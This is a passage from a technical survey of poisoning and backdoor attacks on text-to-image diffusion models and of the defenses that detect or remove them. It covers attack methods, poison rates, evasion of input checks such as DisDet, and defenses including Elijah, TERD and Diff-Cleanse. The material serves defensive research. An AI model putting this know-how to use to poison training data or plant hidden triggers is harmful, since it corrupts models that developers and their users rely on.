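$$\lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x^a)\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\max\big(\lVert\delta\rVert_{\text{LPIPS}} - p,\;0\big).$$

LPIPS measures how different two pictures look to people, and the second term penalizes changes above the limit $p = 0.07$. Processing one picture takes about 94 seconds on a graphics card, so a hundred take under three hours.

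The attack works because a latent diffusion model trains on the encoder's output, not on the pixels. A poisoned image that looks like a dog to a person, and has a caption about a dog, reaches the denoiser as something close to a cat with the same caption. Using generated cats also makes the poisoned examples consistent, so they all push the weights the same way. Ordinary dog pictures vary in pose, lighting and caption, so their effects on the weights partly cancel out.

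Shan and colleagues tested the attack on a model they trained from scratch on a million captioned images, and on finished models, including Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, that they trained further on 100,000 new images. About 50 poisoned images gave a success rate of 70% to 80%, and 200 gave a rate above 84%. The version that used mislabeled images needed 750 of them to reach 85% on the finished models. An attack counted as successful if a classifier did not recognize the requested concept, so the rates include garbled dogs as well as cats.

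The damage also spreads to words with similar meanings, so a user cannot avoid it by typing "puppy" or "husky". The table shows results for SDXL, grouped by each concept's distance from the poisoned one in the text encoder's embedding space.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | Failure rate, 100 poisoned images | Failure rate, 300 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
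| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The last row shows no damage, since clean models also fail up to 8% of the time. But distance between words does not fully explain which prompts the poison affects. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled images in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy painter whose name is far from that phrase in the encoder's embedding space.

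When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL with 100 images each, the whole model deteriorated, and its FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6. With 500 concepts, the FID was 47.4, close to the 49.4 of pure noise. These attacks are much larger than the headline figure of 100 images. Poisoning 250 concepts took 25,000 poisoned images alongside 100,000 clean ones, a poison rate of 20%.

The usual filters did little. Shan and colleagues gave each filter 300 poisoned images per concept and let it discard 10% of the clean data:

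- Checking captions against pictures caught 47% of the poisoned images, and the success rate fell by less than 4 percentage points.
- Removing examples with an unusually high training loss also caught 47%, and success fell by less than 5 points.
- Replacing every caption with one written by the captioning model BLIP reduced success by less than 6 points, because BLIP also saw a dog and wrote "dog".

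Caption checkers use a different image encoder from the generator's, and the perturbation barely affects the checker's encoder. A checker built on the generator's own encoder might do better, but Shan and colleagues did not test one. They also tested with 300 poisoned images, and a filter that removed about half of them left about 159, still more than the attack needs. With only 100 poisoned images, the same filter would have left about 50, which is near the point where the attack starts to weaken.

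### Logos without a trigger word

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to put a company's logo in its pictures whatever the prompt. They first fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of a toy in many settings, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in pictures generated from the prompt "a cozy campfire scene". Because the captions didn't account for the toy, the model apparently learned to treat it as a normal part of any picture.

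To hide a logo in a training picture, an attacker first teaches an image model what the logo looks like. The attacker then adds a little noise to the picture and has the model denoise it with the prompt "logo pasted on it". The logo appears in a natural place, perhaps on a backpack or a mug. The attacker repaints only that spot in the original picture and leaves the caption unchanged.

The attack was tested on 3,000 Midjourney pictures and 78 tarot cards. The table gives the share of SDXL's pictures that contained the logo after the model was fine-tuned on the Midjourney set. The last two columns cover versions of the attack that tie the logo to a phrase many users type anyway, or to pictures of one kind of object.

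| Poison rate | No trigger | "4K, high quality" | "backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0% | – | – |

The attack needs many more altered pictures without a trigger. Altering 25% of the dataset, about 750 pictures, put the logo in only one output in ten. Tying the logo to "backpack" worked far better with only 5% altered, about 150 pictures, for the same reason that Nightshade needs so few images. The high rates are still realistic here because the attacker publishes the whole dataset and can alter every picture in it.

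Checking captions does not help because the captions remain correct. When GPT-4o was shown one picture at a time, it rejected altered pictures about as often as originals. It did much better when shown several together, because the same logo kept appearing, though it still missed some. Looking for repeated shapes across a dataset seems the right defense, but Jang and colleagues did not develop an efficient way to do it for a large collection.

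A second model trained on pictures from the first also drew the logo. *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification* (Sun, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect in which commercial editors turn a nearly invisible logo into a visible one, but in that paper the attacker trains the first model.

### A copyrighted picture in pieces

Wang, Shen and colleagues consider an attacker who owns the copyright in a picture and wants to sue a developer for reproducing it. The developer has removed the picture from the training data, so the attack, SilentBadDiffusion, adds it back in parts.

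A language model that can read images lists the main elements of the original picture, about five on average, and describes each with a phrase. Another program cuts the elements out, and an image generator paints a new scene around each one. Each new picture contains only one element of the original and has an accurate caption. After a diffusion model is trained on these pictures, a prompt that combines all the phrases makes it reassemble the original.

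An output counted as a copy if a copy-detection program gave it a similarity score above 0.5. The closest poisoned pictures averaged 0.43 to 0.44, not far below that limit. But a stricter limit would also remove clean pictures, because in a set of Pokémon images, the closest clean picture to each target averaged 0.49.

With Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a poison rate of 10%, about 48% of outputs copied the target when the targets were Midjourney pictures. Wang and colleagues then kept the number of poisoned pictures at 118 on average and added clean ones:

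| Clean images | Poison rate | Outputs that copy the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
| 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.1% |

The paper's abstract gives the 0.20% rate but omits that only about one picture in a hundred was a copy at that rate. That might be enough for a lawsuit, where the attacker can keep generating pictures until a copy appears, but it would be a poor attack for almost any other purpose.

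The title's claim about stronger models is based on five versions of Stable Diffusion. At a 10% poison rate, the share of copies rose from 18% for version 1.1 to 48% for 1.4, then fell to 45% for 1.5. These versions share a design and differ mainly in how long they trained, so the experiment does not cover newer kinds of model.

### Ten pictures for a ControlNet

In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) poisoned a ControlNet that takes an outline as its guiding image. They pasted a logo into the corner of a photograph, computed the outline of the result, and paired this outline with one fixed explicit picture. Training used the ordinary loss.

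Each training set had only 1,000 images, so a 1% poison rate means ten poisoned images. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's image.

| Training images | Base model | 1% (10 pictures) | 5% (50 pictures) | 10% (100 pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Celebrity faces | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
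| Celebrity faces | Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

More poison sometimes made the attack less effective, probably because of chance differences between runs. The results also slightly overstate the attack's success, because Lapid and Dubin stopped training once the attack worked every time on 50 test examples. A real developer who didn't know about the attack could not do that. Training ran for up to 100 passes through the data, so even at the lowest poisoning rate the model could be trained on the same explicit picture up to a thousand times.

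This attack should be easy to catch before training. The poisoned outlines do not match their pictures, so a developer could recompute the outline from each picture and compare the two. An ordinary filter for explicit content would also find the poisoned pictures. A user can disable the backdoor by setting the ControlNet's influence below 0.4, but this weakens control over the composition.

### Corrupted preferences

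Many recent image models go through a last stage of training on human preferences. People see two pictures for the same prompt and choose the better one. In one method, a reward model learns to predict these choices by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(p,x_w) - r(p,x_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is its score, $p$ the prompt, $x_w$ the winning picture, $x_l$ the losing one and $\sigma$ a function that turns the difference into a probability. The image model then trains to earn high scores. Another method, DPO, skips the reward model and trains the image model directly on the pairs.

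*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao et al., 2025) presents BadReward, an attack on this stage. For example, an attacker who wants every generated CEO to be bald submits a good picture of a CEO with hair and a worse picture of a CEO. The good picture has a faint perturbation, at most 8/255 per pixel value, that makes an image encoder respond as if the man were bald. Raters honestly pick the better picture, and the model learns to favor baldness.

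Duan and colleagues used 44,900 clean pairs and a poison rate of 2%, or roughly 900 pairs. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5, as the share of pictures that contained the target:

| Words in the prompt | Target | Clean model | After poisoned DPO | After poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "traffic accident" | Blood | 4.7% | 40.6% | 92.6% |
| "attractive lady" | Black skin | 1.6% | 87.5% | 67.6% |
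| "CEO" | Baldness | 9.4% | 92.2% | 64.8% |
| "fruit" | Strawberries | 6.3% | 96.9% | 89.8% |
| "old" | Eyeglasses | 7.8% | 92.2% | 87.5% |
| "cat" | Anime style | 0.0% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

The attack failed with cats because the clean model never drew an anime cat in 256 attempts, leaving the reward model almost nothing to reward. The same attack worked on SDXL, which occasionally draws anime cats.

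In a small blind test with 120 pairs, raters preferred the doctored picture in 92% of cases and flagged fewer than 1% as suspicious. Six statistical filters caught under 7% of the poisoned pairs when set to discard 1% of the clean ones. The best caught 24% when set to discard 5% of the clean pairs.

BadReward's weak point is that the attacker must be able to submit pictures for rating and know which encoder the developer uses. In the public dataset that Duan and colleagues used, 19 image generators produced the pictures and people scored them, so an ordinary rater on such a project might never get a chance to submit a doctored picture. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this access and have not shown that it exists.

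Preference training can also undo earlier poisoning. After Stable Diffusion 3.5 was fine-tuned on poisoned data so that "joker" produced Donald Trump, clean preference training gradually removed the effect. Nightshade was more durable under ordinary training, with a success rate of 84% after training on 200,000 more clean images, but that test started from 500 poisoned images.

### Counts against rates

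The number of clean examples that teach the model something different about the same prompt matters more than the number of poisoned images or the poison rate, neither of which predicts success well on its own. Ten poisoned images nearly always worked on a ControlNet in some runs, while 118 hardly worked on Stable Diffusion with 60,000 clean images. Nightshade succeeded at a poison rate of 0.1%, while Silent Branding at 25% usually failed to produce a logo.

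Shan and colleagues found that, for the model they trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed for a 90% success rate was proportional to the number of clean images related to the concept, at about 2%. Their million training images contained about 2,260 related images per concept on average, so about 45 poisoned images would be enough.

In the full LAION-Aesthetic dataset, about 0.104% of images, or some 624,000, relate to dragons, and 2% of that is about 12,500. The same calculation for "portrait" gives nearly 400,000. This extrapolates far beyond the experiment, but it suggests that the well-known hundred poisoned images would not corrupt a common word in a model trained from scratch on hundreds of millions of images.

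The hundred poisoned images do work when a developer updates a finished model. At the rate found in LAION-Aesthetic, about 100 of every 100,000 new images would have "dog" in the caption. A hundred poisoned dog images would therefore equal the clean ones in number, and they are much more consistent. Shan and colleagues note that companies often update existing models because training from scratch is expensive. The first Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 to train.

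Their million-image model is the only case here of a text-to-image system trained from scratch on poisoned data, and training took eight days on one graphics card. The other text-to-image results all come from fine-tuning existing models, often on a few thousand images or fewer. These results are good evidence about hobbyists and small companies that fine-tune on other people's data, but much weaker evidence about a laboratory that trains a new model on a billion images.

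### Poison as protection

Shan and colleagues built Nightshade for artists. An artist who objects to a company training on her work can join an opt-out list or add a "do not crawl" notice to her website, but the company can ignore both, and she has no reliable way to find out. If enough unlicensed pictures are poisoned, ignoring these requests becomes risky, and licensing pictures looks cheaper. The same group's earlier tool, Glaze, protects an artist's style against people who fine-tune on a handful of her pictures. Glaze needed about 800 images to do what Nightshade does with 100.

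The free Nightshade program had 250,000 downloads in its first five days, so the idea clearly appealed to artists. It is a reasonable response to an imbalance of power. But the downloads are not evidence that it has damaged any commercial model, and damaging a model would also harm its other users.

Shan and colleagues argue that detection would also count as a success, since a developer who filters out poisoned pictures is no longer training on them. That argument holds only if the developer discards the pictures. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) reports that the changes made by Glaze and Nightshade have regular patterns that a detector can recognize, and that using both tools on one picture makes them easier to detect. The paper also describes LightShed, a program that reconstructs the perturbation and subtracts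 it, so that a developer can keep the picture.

The same contest takes place on a smaller scale with textual inversion, which learns a vector for one new word. An owner perturbs the few photographs that somebody might train on, so the poison rate can be 100%. In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied how this spoils the new word on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by replacing the word's vector with random ones and mapping where the denoiser's prediction changed. The changes clustered on the object when the word was learned from clean photographs, but scattered far into the background when it was learned from poisoned ones.

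The damage occurred mostly at low and middle timesteps. At very high timesteps the noisy image is almost pure noise, so predicting the noise is easy and the vector receives little correction. At timestep 0 the image contains no noise, so the best prediction is zero for any prompt. Most learning therefore happens between these extremes, and so does most of the poisoning, because the attacker computes the perturbation from the same loss.

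Styborski and colleagues used this to defeat the poison. They compressed the photographs as JPEG files, trained only at high timesteps and ignored the loss outside the object. Against six kinds of poison, the new word worked about as well as one learned from clean photographs. They present the method as a defense, although it also removes the protection that poison gives an owner's photographs.

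## Detecting and removing backdoors

Someone who has downloaded a diffusion model can either check it for a backdoor or screen every input before the model processes it. Checking the model is slower, but it only has to be done once and can lead to a repair. The first studies covered triggers in the starting noise of small models that don't take prompts.

### Clipping and neuron pruning

Chou and colleagues tried two countermeasures against BadDiffusion and came across the better one by accident. At each step of DDPM sampling, the program estimates the finished image, $\hat x_0$, and cuts any value outside the range from −1 to 1 back to the nearest end of it. The program then takes the step with the clipped estimate:

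$$x_{t-1} = \sigma_t z + \frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\Big[\beta_t\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\text{clip}(\hat x_0) + (1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})\sqrt{\alpha_t}\;x_t\Big].$$

Without the clipping, this is the ordinary DDPM sampler written in another form.

Chou and colleagues suspected that clipping weakens the trigger's influence, and left the mechanism to future work. The formulas suggest an explanation. At a pixel where the trigger is white ($r = 1$) and the attacker's picture is black, a perfect BadDiffusion denoiser leads to an estimate of about 76 for the clean pixel at the first sampling step, although the maximum pixel value is 1. This large estimate keeps the trigger near full strength during the early steps, as the altered forward process requires. Clipping the estimate to 1 makes the trigger fade far too fast. By timestep 900 the pixel averages about 0.4, but the denoiser was trained on noisy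 images in which it averages about 0.97.

The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10 with a gray square as the trigger. The "corner" target is a simple pattern in one corner of the image.

| Target | Poison rate | Error without clipping | Error with clipping | FID without clipping | FID with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 20% | 0.00001 | 0.109 | 8.89 | 8.90 |
| Hat | 50% | 0.00001 | 0.101 | 10.25 | 10.11 |
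| Corner | 20% | 0.00015 | 0.050 | 12.86 | 12.99 |
| Corner | 70% | 0.00001 | 0.027 | 28.52 | 28.11 |

Clipping does not reduce image quality, and it requires no knowledge of the trigger. It works less well against heavy poisoning. In the last row, the outputs had a structural similarity of 0.59 to the attacker's pattern, on a scale where 1 means identical, so they still contained part of the pattern. Clipping also relies on values having a fixed range, as pixels do but the latents in Stable Diffusion do not. Chou and colleagues expected that an attacker who knew about clipping could probably get around it, but did not test this.

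Chou and colleagues also tried adversarial neuron pruning, a defense developed for classifiers. It perturbs a network's weights, which is meant to make a backdoored classifier collapse to the attacker's label and so show which neurons to remove. They perturbed the weights of backdoored denoisers to see whether the attacker's picture would appear. In one of the best runs, the error between the output and that picture fell to 0.013 on the third pass through the data, then jumped to 0.106 on the fourth. A defender who has never seen the picture would not know to stop after the third. At a poison rate of 5% and twice the learning rate, the error rose with every pass. Chou and colleagues judged the method too unstable to rely on and did not prune any neurons.

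### Reconstructing the trigger

BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion all shift the average of the starting noise and train the denoiser to carry that shift from step to step. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first backdoor defense designed for diffusion models, which relies on this shift. It needs the model's weights but no training images and no knowledge of the attack.

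The first stage is trigger inversion, which means reconstructing an unknown trigger from the suspect model. Elijah starts from a random pattern $\tau$ and adjusts it to minimize

$$\big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon + \tau,\, T)\big] - \lambda\tau \,\big\rVert,$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ for DDPM models. In words, when the denoiser receives many samples of noise with $\tau$ added, its average answer should be half of $\tau$. This fits BadDiffusion closely, since the correct answers for its altered examples contain almost exactly half of the trigger. An and colleagues settled on 0.5 by trying values from 0 to 1 on some of their models. They only look at the last timestep, $T$, where the noisy input is simple to produce.

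The second stage generates 16 images from noise containing the recovered pattern and computes two numbers from them. The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of images. Total variation measures how much neighboring pixels differ, so it is high for noise and low for a clear picture. A backdoored model should produce 16 copies of one clear picture, so both numbers should be low. A clean model was not trained on such a pattern and tends to produce varied, poor images.

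Elijah then needs a rule for what counts as low. An and colleagues trained a classifier on clean models and on models backdoored by a different attack from the one under test. They also tried setting a limit from clean models alone, so that 5% of them would raise a false alarm. They tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, trained on CIFAR-10 or on images of faces. For each type of attack, accuracy was 98% to 100% with the classifier and 92% to 100% with the limit.

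To repair a model, Elijah keeps a frozen copy of it, written $\epsilon_f$, and retrains the original with the loss

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau, T) - \epsilon_f(\epsilon, T)\rVert + \lVert \epsilon_\theta(\epsilon, T) - \epsilon_f(\epsilon, T)\rVert + L,$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training loss. The first term makes the model respond to the pattern as if it were not there, and the second keeps its response to plain noise unchanged. With these two terms alone, 20 updates disabled the attacker's trigger, but a new search found another pattern that still produced the hidden picture. Ordinary training closed that gap. It requires images, and An and colleagues got equally good results with a tenth of the real training set and with the same number of images generated by the suspect model. A backdoored model makes good pictures when the trigger is absent, so the defender can use the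 model to produce the material for its own repair.

Fine-tuning on the clean images without the other two loss terms left the attack's success rate close to 100%. With the full loss, the rate fell to almost zero within five passes through the data. For each type of model, the repair cut the average success rate by 96% to 100%. FID worsened by 3% on average and by 25% with two of the fast samplers.

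An and colleagues also tested Elijah against attackers who know how it works. One attack suppressed the shift at timestep $T$ during training. Another trained timestep $T$ only on clean data and introduced the shift one step later. Neither produced a working backdoor, because the trigger must survive the first sampling step to affect later ones. Both attacks targeted the search for the trigger, but the assumption that triggered outputs all look alike is easier to attack. TrojDiff can make a model generate any horse instead of one particular picture, and DIFF2, an attack on models used for purification, produces a different output for every input.

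### How Elijah did in other hands

Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, and Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, each reran Elijah as a baseline for their own defenses. The first two columns of results give the share of all models that Elijah classified correctly.

| Attack and model | Accuracy, An and colleagues | Accuracy, Jiang and colleagues | Backdoored models caught, Mo and colleagues | Clean models wrongly flagged, Mo and colleagues |
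|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 52% | 0% |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, CIFAR-10, fast samplers | 100% | 62% | 62% | 97% |
| VillanDiffusion, latent model of faces | 100% | 50% | – | – |

Elijah flagged every model for TrojDiff in the last two columns, so those results don't help a user tell backdoored models from clean ones. The groups' results differ partly because they set up the test differently. Elijah's classifier learns from other backdoored models, and Mo and colleagues gave it examples of only one trigger and one target, both from BadDiffusion. An and colleagues gave it far more varied examples. Rival researchers also have a motive to find weak spots. But a defender would not know which attack to collect examples of, so Mo and colleagues' harder test is probably closer to practice.

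The triggers that Elijah recovered from VillanDiffusion models also worked poorly. When Jiang and colleagues put them into the noise, the attacker's picture appeared at most 12% of the time.

### Two other ways to find a trigger

Mo and colleagues trace Elijah's trouble to the fixed value of 0.5. It describes BadDiffusion, but a TrojDiff denoiser predicts the noise alone, with no share of the trigger, and the share in VillanDiffusion depends on settings that only the attacker knows. Their method, TERD, avoids having to guess. It takes two samples of noise, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, adds the same candidate pattern $r$ to both, and searches for the $r$ that minimizes

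$$\big\lVert [\epsilon_\theta(x_t(\epsilon_1, r), t) - \epsilon_1] - [\epsilon_\theta(x_t(\epsilon_2, r), t) - \epsilon_2] \big\rVert - \lambda\lVert r\rVert.$$

Suppose the trigger is white at some pixel and the two draws of noise there are 0.5 and −1. A BadDiffusion denoiser predicts about 1 and −0.5, an error of about 0.5 each time, while a TrojDiff denoiser predicts 0.5 and −1, with no error. For each denoiser the two errors are equal, so subtracting one from the other cancels the unknown share of the trigger. The last term stops the search from settling on an empty pattern.

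The defender would normally need the attacker's target image to compute $x_t$. In the noisiest 1% of timesteps, that image contributes almost nothing to $x_t$, so TERD replaces it with random noise. A second stage runs a ten-step DDIM sampler from the recovered trigger, uses the result as an estimate of the target image, and refines the trigger with it.

TERD judges a model by the recovered trigger, without examining the images that the trigger produces. For BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, it computes $r_i^2/2$ for each value $r_i$ in the trigger, which measures how far that value shifts the noise from a standard normal distribution. A trigger spread over the whole image gives these measurements a high average, and a small patch gives them a high variance. On clean models, the trigger search ends near zero, so the average and variance are both low. TERD can also screen inputs by checking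 whether a given noise sample is more probable with the recovered trigger or without it.

In their main comparison, Mo and colleagues tested TERD on 100 clean and 120 backdoored models, plus 50,000 samples of noise, and it made no mistakes. It also made none on two face datasets. Recovering a trigger took 11 to 24 minutes on one graphics card, while training a model took 30 to 54 hours. Like Elijah, TERD needs the weights and other models for comparison. One version used 5 clean and 50 backdoored models, and the other used 100 clean ones.

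The recovered triggers were not accurate copies. Their average L2 distance from the true triggers was 20.7 for BadDiffusion and 30.0 for VillanDiffusion. For comparison, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 1 gives a distance of 55. Detection evidently does not need an accurate copy, at least when the trigger is strong.

Mo and colleagues then weakened the triggers to make them harder to detect. When they scaled the TrojDiff trigger down to a tenth of its strength, TERD began to miss backdoors, but the models' normal images also became much worse because the denoiser could no longer distinguish triggered noise from ordinary noise. They concluded that an attacker gains little by weakening the trigger. The later TooBad attack casts doubt on that conclusion because its faint triggers do little damage to normal images. By TERD's formula, such a trigger has an average score of at most 0.002,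 compared with about 0.1 for a white square of 14 by 14 pixels. Whether TERD could still distinguish a model with such a trigger from a clean one depends on how close to zero the clean models' scores are.

Diff-Cleanse searches for any trigger pattern that makes the model's outputs alike, since this is the effect the attacker wants. For each candidate pattern, it generates a batch of images, converts them to vectors with CLIP's image encoder, and adjusts the pattern to raise the average similarity between the vectors. It needs the model's weights, but it doesn't need comparison models or a guess about the attacker's formulas.

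Diff-Cleanse reports a backdoor when at least half of the generated images are near-copies of one another. However, every diffusion model, clean or not, has some input that makes it produce only black squares or static, and searching for similarity alone often finds such an input. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for images with very low or very high entropy, a measure of detail. In a test on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, the penalty raised accuracy from 65% to 100% on the BadDiffusion models and from 51%, about chance, to 97% on the VillanDiffusion models.

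Jiang and colleagues repair a model by removing whole channels, the groups of weights that each produce one layer of features. They estimate how much each channel matters for normal images and for triggered ones, then cut the channels with the largest gap between the two. Cutting 1% to 2% reduced the attack's success rate by 78 to 100 percentage points, while an existing pruning method that ignores the trigger had to cut 5% to 13%. When they set the trigger-sensitive channels to zero instead of removing them, the attacker's picture began to appear even without the trigger.

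The pruned model then needs about 40 minutes of fine-tuning on its own generated images. Even after that, its FID was 2.8 to 4.1 points worse. This is a noticeable loss for a CIFAR-10 model with an FID of around 9, though Jiang and colleagues call it a minimal compromise.

The Diff-Cleanse paper also simulated an attacker who trains the model to respond as similarly as possible to normal and triggered noise, so that no channel stands out. A strong version of this attack ruined training, and Diff-Cleanse detected and removed the backdoor in two milder versions. The paper did not test an attacker who deliberately makes the triggered outputs diverse, which is a more direct way to counter a search for similar outputs. When TrojDiff's target was a class of images, the recovered triggers worked only 71% to 73% of the time, although Diff-Cleanse still recognized all of these models as backdoored.

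### Checking the starting noise

A company that lets customers supply the starting noise can check that noise for backdoor triggers without examining the model. *DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) sorts the values of an input into 50 bins and scores how far the resulting histogram differs from that of ordinary noise. It flags inputs that score more than three standard deviations above the average for clean samples, a threshold that lets through more than 99.8% of clean noise. A harmless user whose noise is flagged only has to draw new noise.

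On CIFAR-10, the check's limit was 0.067. Noise with TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger scored 0.183, and noise with BadDiffusion's glasses trigger scored 0.269. The check caught all the noise with these triggers on both CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

Sui and colleagues next designed a trigger to evade their own check. They trained it to minimize both the score and the clean denoiser's prediction error on triggered noise, then planted the backdoor using TrojDiff's method. On CIFAR-10, the new trigger scored 0.025, lower than the 0.031 of ordinary noise. It passed the check 99.9% of the time and made the model generate horses in 82.0% of attempts with DDPM. When the target was a single fixed picture, the success rate was 99.9%.

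The histogram counts how many values fall into each bin but ignores where they are in the image. TrojDiff's triggered noise is random noise scaled by 0.6 plus a fixed pattern. If the pattern's values also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the sum has a variance of $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$, the same as ordinary noise. Training pushed the trigger toward larger and more noise-like values.

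Such a trigger is still the same every time, which suggests a possible defense that Sui and colleagues did not test. The correlation between two unrelated samples of CIFAR-10 noise is usually within 0.04 of zero. Two samples with this trigger would have a correlation of about 0.64. A service that remembers past inputs could detect the repetition if the attacker uses the trigger more than once.

The check does not apply to inpainting, where the user supplies a photograph, and there is no externally supplied noise to inspect when the victim's own computer draws it.

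### A recovered trigger can be better than the original

Truong and Le criticize DisDet for leaving out trigger inversion and Elijah for considering only the first denoising step. In BadDiffusion's altered diffusion process, the trigger is at 99% of its strength at timestep 1,000, 72% at timestep 500 and 5% at timestep 100. Denoising therefore removes most of the trigger in steps that Elijah does not consider.

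Their method, PureDiffusion, looks for a pattern that shifts the denoiser's output by the right amount at many timesteps. That amount changes at every step and depends on the attack, so they worked out three ways to calculate it, for defenders with different levels of access. As a real trigger disappears during denoising, two runs that started from different noise should move toward the same image, and a second loss favors patterns that have this effect. PureDiffusion then decides whether the model is backdoored by checking both the pattern, as TERD does, and the similarity of the outputs, as Elijah does. Truong and Le report almost perfect detection, including in the hard cases where Elijah and TERD often failed. Their method covers only backdoors in the denoiser that respond to noise.

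The same search also helps an attacker. Backdoor training teaches the model to respond to a range of patterns around the chosen trigger, which may not be the most effective of them. An and colleagues had already noticed that the triggers they recovered worked despite looking different from the real ones. In Truong and Le's attack, the attacker plants a backdoor with brief training, runs PureDiffusion on the result, and uses the recovered pattern as the trigger from then on. This raised the success rate to nearly 100% and cut the number of training epochs by a factor of 10 to 20. Their later attack, TooBad, runs the search before training starts.

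Publishing a better way to reconstruct triggers also gives attackers a better way to choose them. Publishing still seems worthwhile, since attackers already had working methods and defenders had few. But it also means that defenses that work only against hand-drawn triggers, such as white squares and stop signs, will soon be outdated.

### Screening prompts

Mo and colleagues left word triggers out of their study, arguing that a defender can clean the text encoder or have people inspect the results. Jiang and colleagues gave a similar reason. Cleaning the encoder works against *Rickrolling the Artist*, where the user can replace the tampered encoder with the official copy, but not against BadT2I or EvilEdit, which change only the denoiser.

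Most defenses against word triggers examine each prompt as it arrives. T2IShield, from 2024, compares the cross-attention maps of the words in the prompt. For the prompt "a dog on a sofa", the map for "dog" is normally bright where the dog will be, and the map for "sofa" is bright somewhere else. When the prompt contains a trigger, the maps become alike, because the attacker's target overrides the contributions of the separate words. A program can average the maps, measure each one's distance from the average, and flag the prompt if the distances are small.

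T2IShield needs access to the model's internal layers. It should work best against attacks that replace the whole picture. An attack that only swaps a dog on a sofa for a cat leaves the sofa in place, so the cross-attention maps for different words may remain quite distinct.

UFID detects inputs that contain a backdoor trigger, using only the model's inputs and outputs. It alters the input slightly, generates several pictures and compares them. Random additions to an ordinary prompt change the picture, but a prompt containing the trigger keeps producing the attacker's picture. Every request therefore requires several pictures instead of one. The method is weakest when the attacker's change is small, such as a logo in the corner, because the pictures can differ in every other respect.

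NaviT2I (cited as NaviDet in *Backdoor Sentinel*) measures how much each word in the prompt changes the activity of the denoiser's neurons. A trigger must pull the image away from what the rest of the prompt describes, so it tends to cause a larger change than an ordinary word. The effect appears in the first denoising steps, so a service can check for a trigger without generating the full image.

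*Backdoor Sentinel* compares the denoiser's noise predictions at neighboring timesteps. These predictions change gradually for a normal prompt, but a trigger disturbs this consistency. This kind of check requires access to the intermediate predictions but not the weights, so it would suit an outside auditor when a company does not want to share its model. After detection, *Backdoor Sentinel* also repairs the model.

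*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) varies the strength of cross-attention and uses the model's internal responses to tell triggered prompts from normal ones. The method requires full access to the weights and a small set of prompts known to be harmless, but no knowledge of the trigger, the target or how the attacker planted the backdoor.

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026) presents a method that learns how denoising normally proceeds and detects prompts for which it proceeds differently. Unlike Elijah, which had this weakness, the method doesn't need examples of backdoored models. The tests cover Stable Diffusion 1.5, the larger SDXL and the transformer-based Stable Diffusion 3.5, a much wider range than the old U-Net models that most earlier studies used. The triggers include an invisible character, a Cyrillic "o" and the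 phrases "beautiful cat", "cool car" and "I like this photo." The test set for each attack has 1,000 normal prompts and 1,000 prompts with the trigger.

An even split like this makes detectors easy to compare but is a poor guide to how they perform in daily use. A detector that catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones is 95% accurate on an evenly split test. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, though, it raises about 500 false alarms for each triggered prompt it catches. A service could tolerate this if flagged prompts only went to a second, slower check, but not if it refused them.

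Knowing which words form the trigger is more useful than knowing only that one is present, so the September 2026 tests also measure how often the method identifies every part of the trigger correctly. A defender who knows the trigger can add it to normal training captions, a method that quickly removed BadT2I's backdoor. The defender can also use EvilEdit's matrix formula to give the trigger the key and value of a harmless phrase, but this has the same side effects on similar words as the attack.

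### Scanning a LoRA's vocabulary

Text encoders split prompts into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 49,000 entries for the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A defender can check every token in a vocabulary of that size, but not every possible image. Liu and Zhang's TokenScanner checks the vocabulary for LoRA files, looking for tokens to which the LoRA responds unusually strongly. It does this without generating images, which would take far longer.

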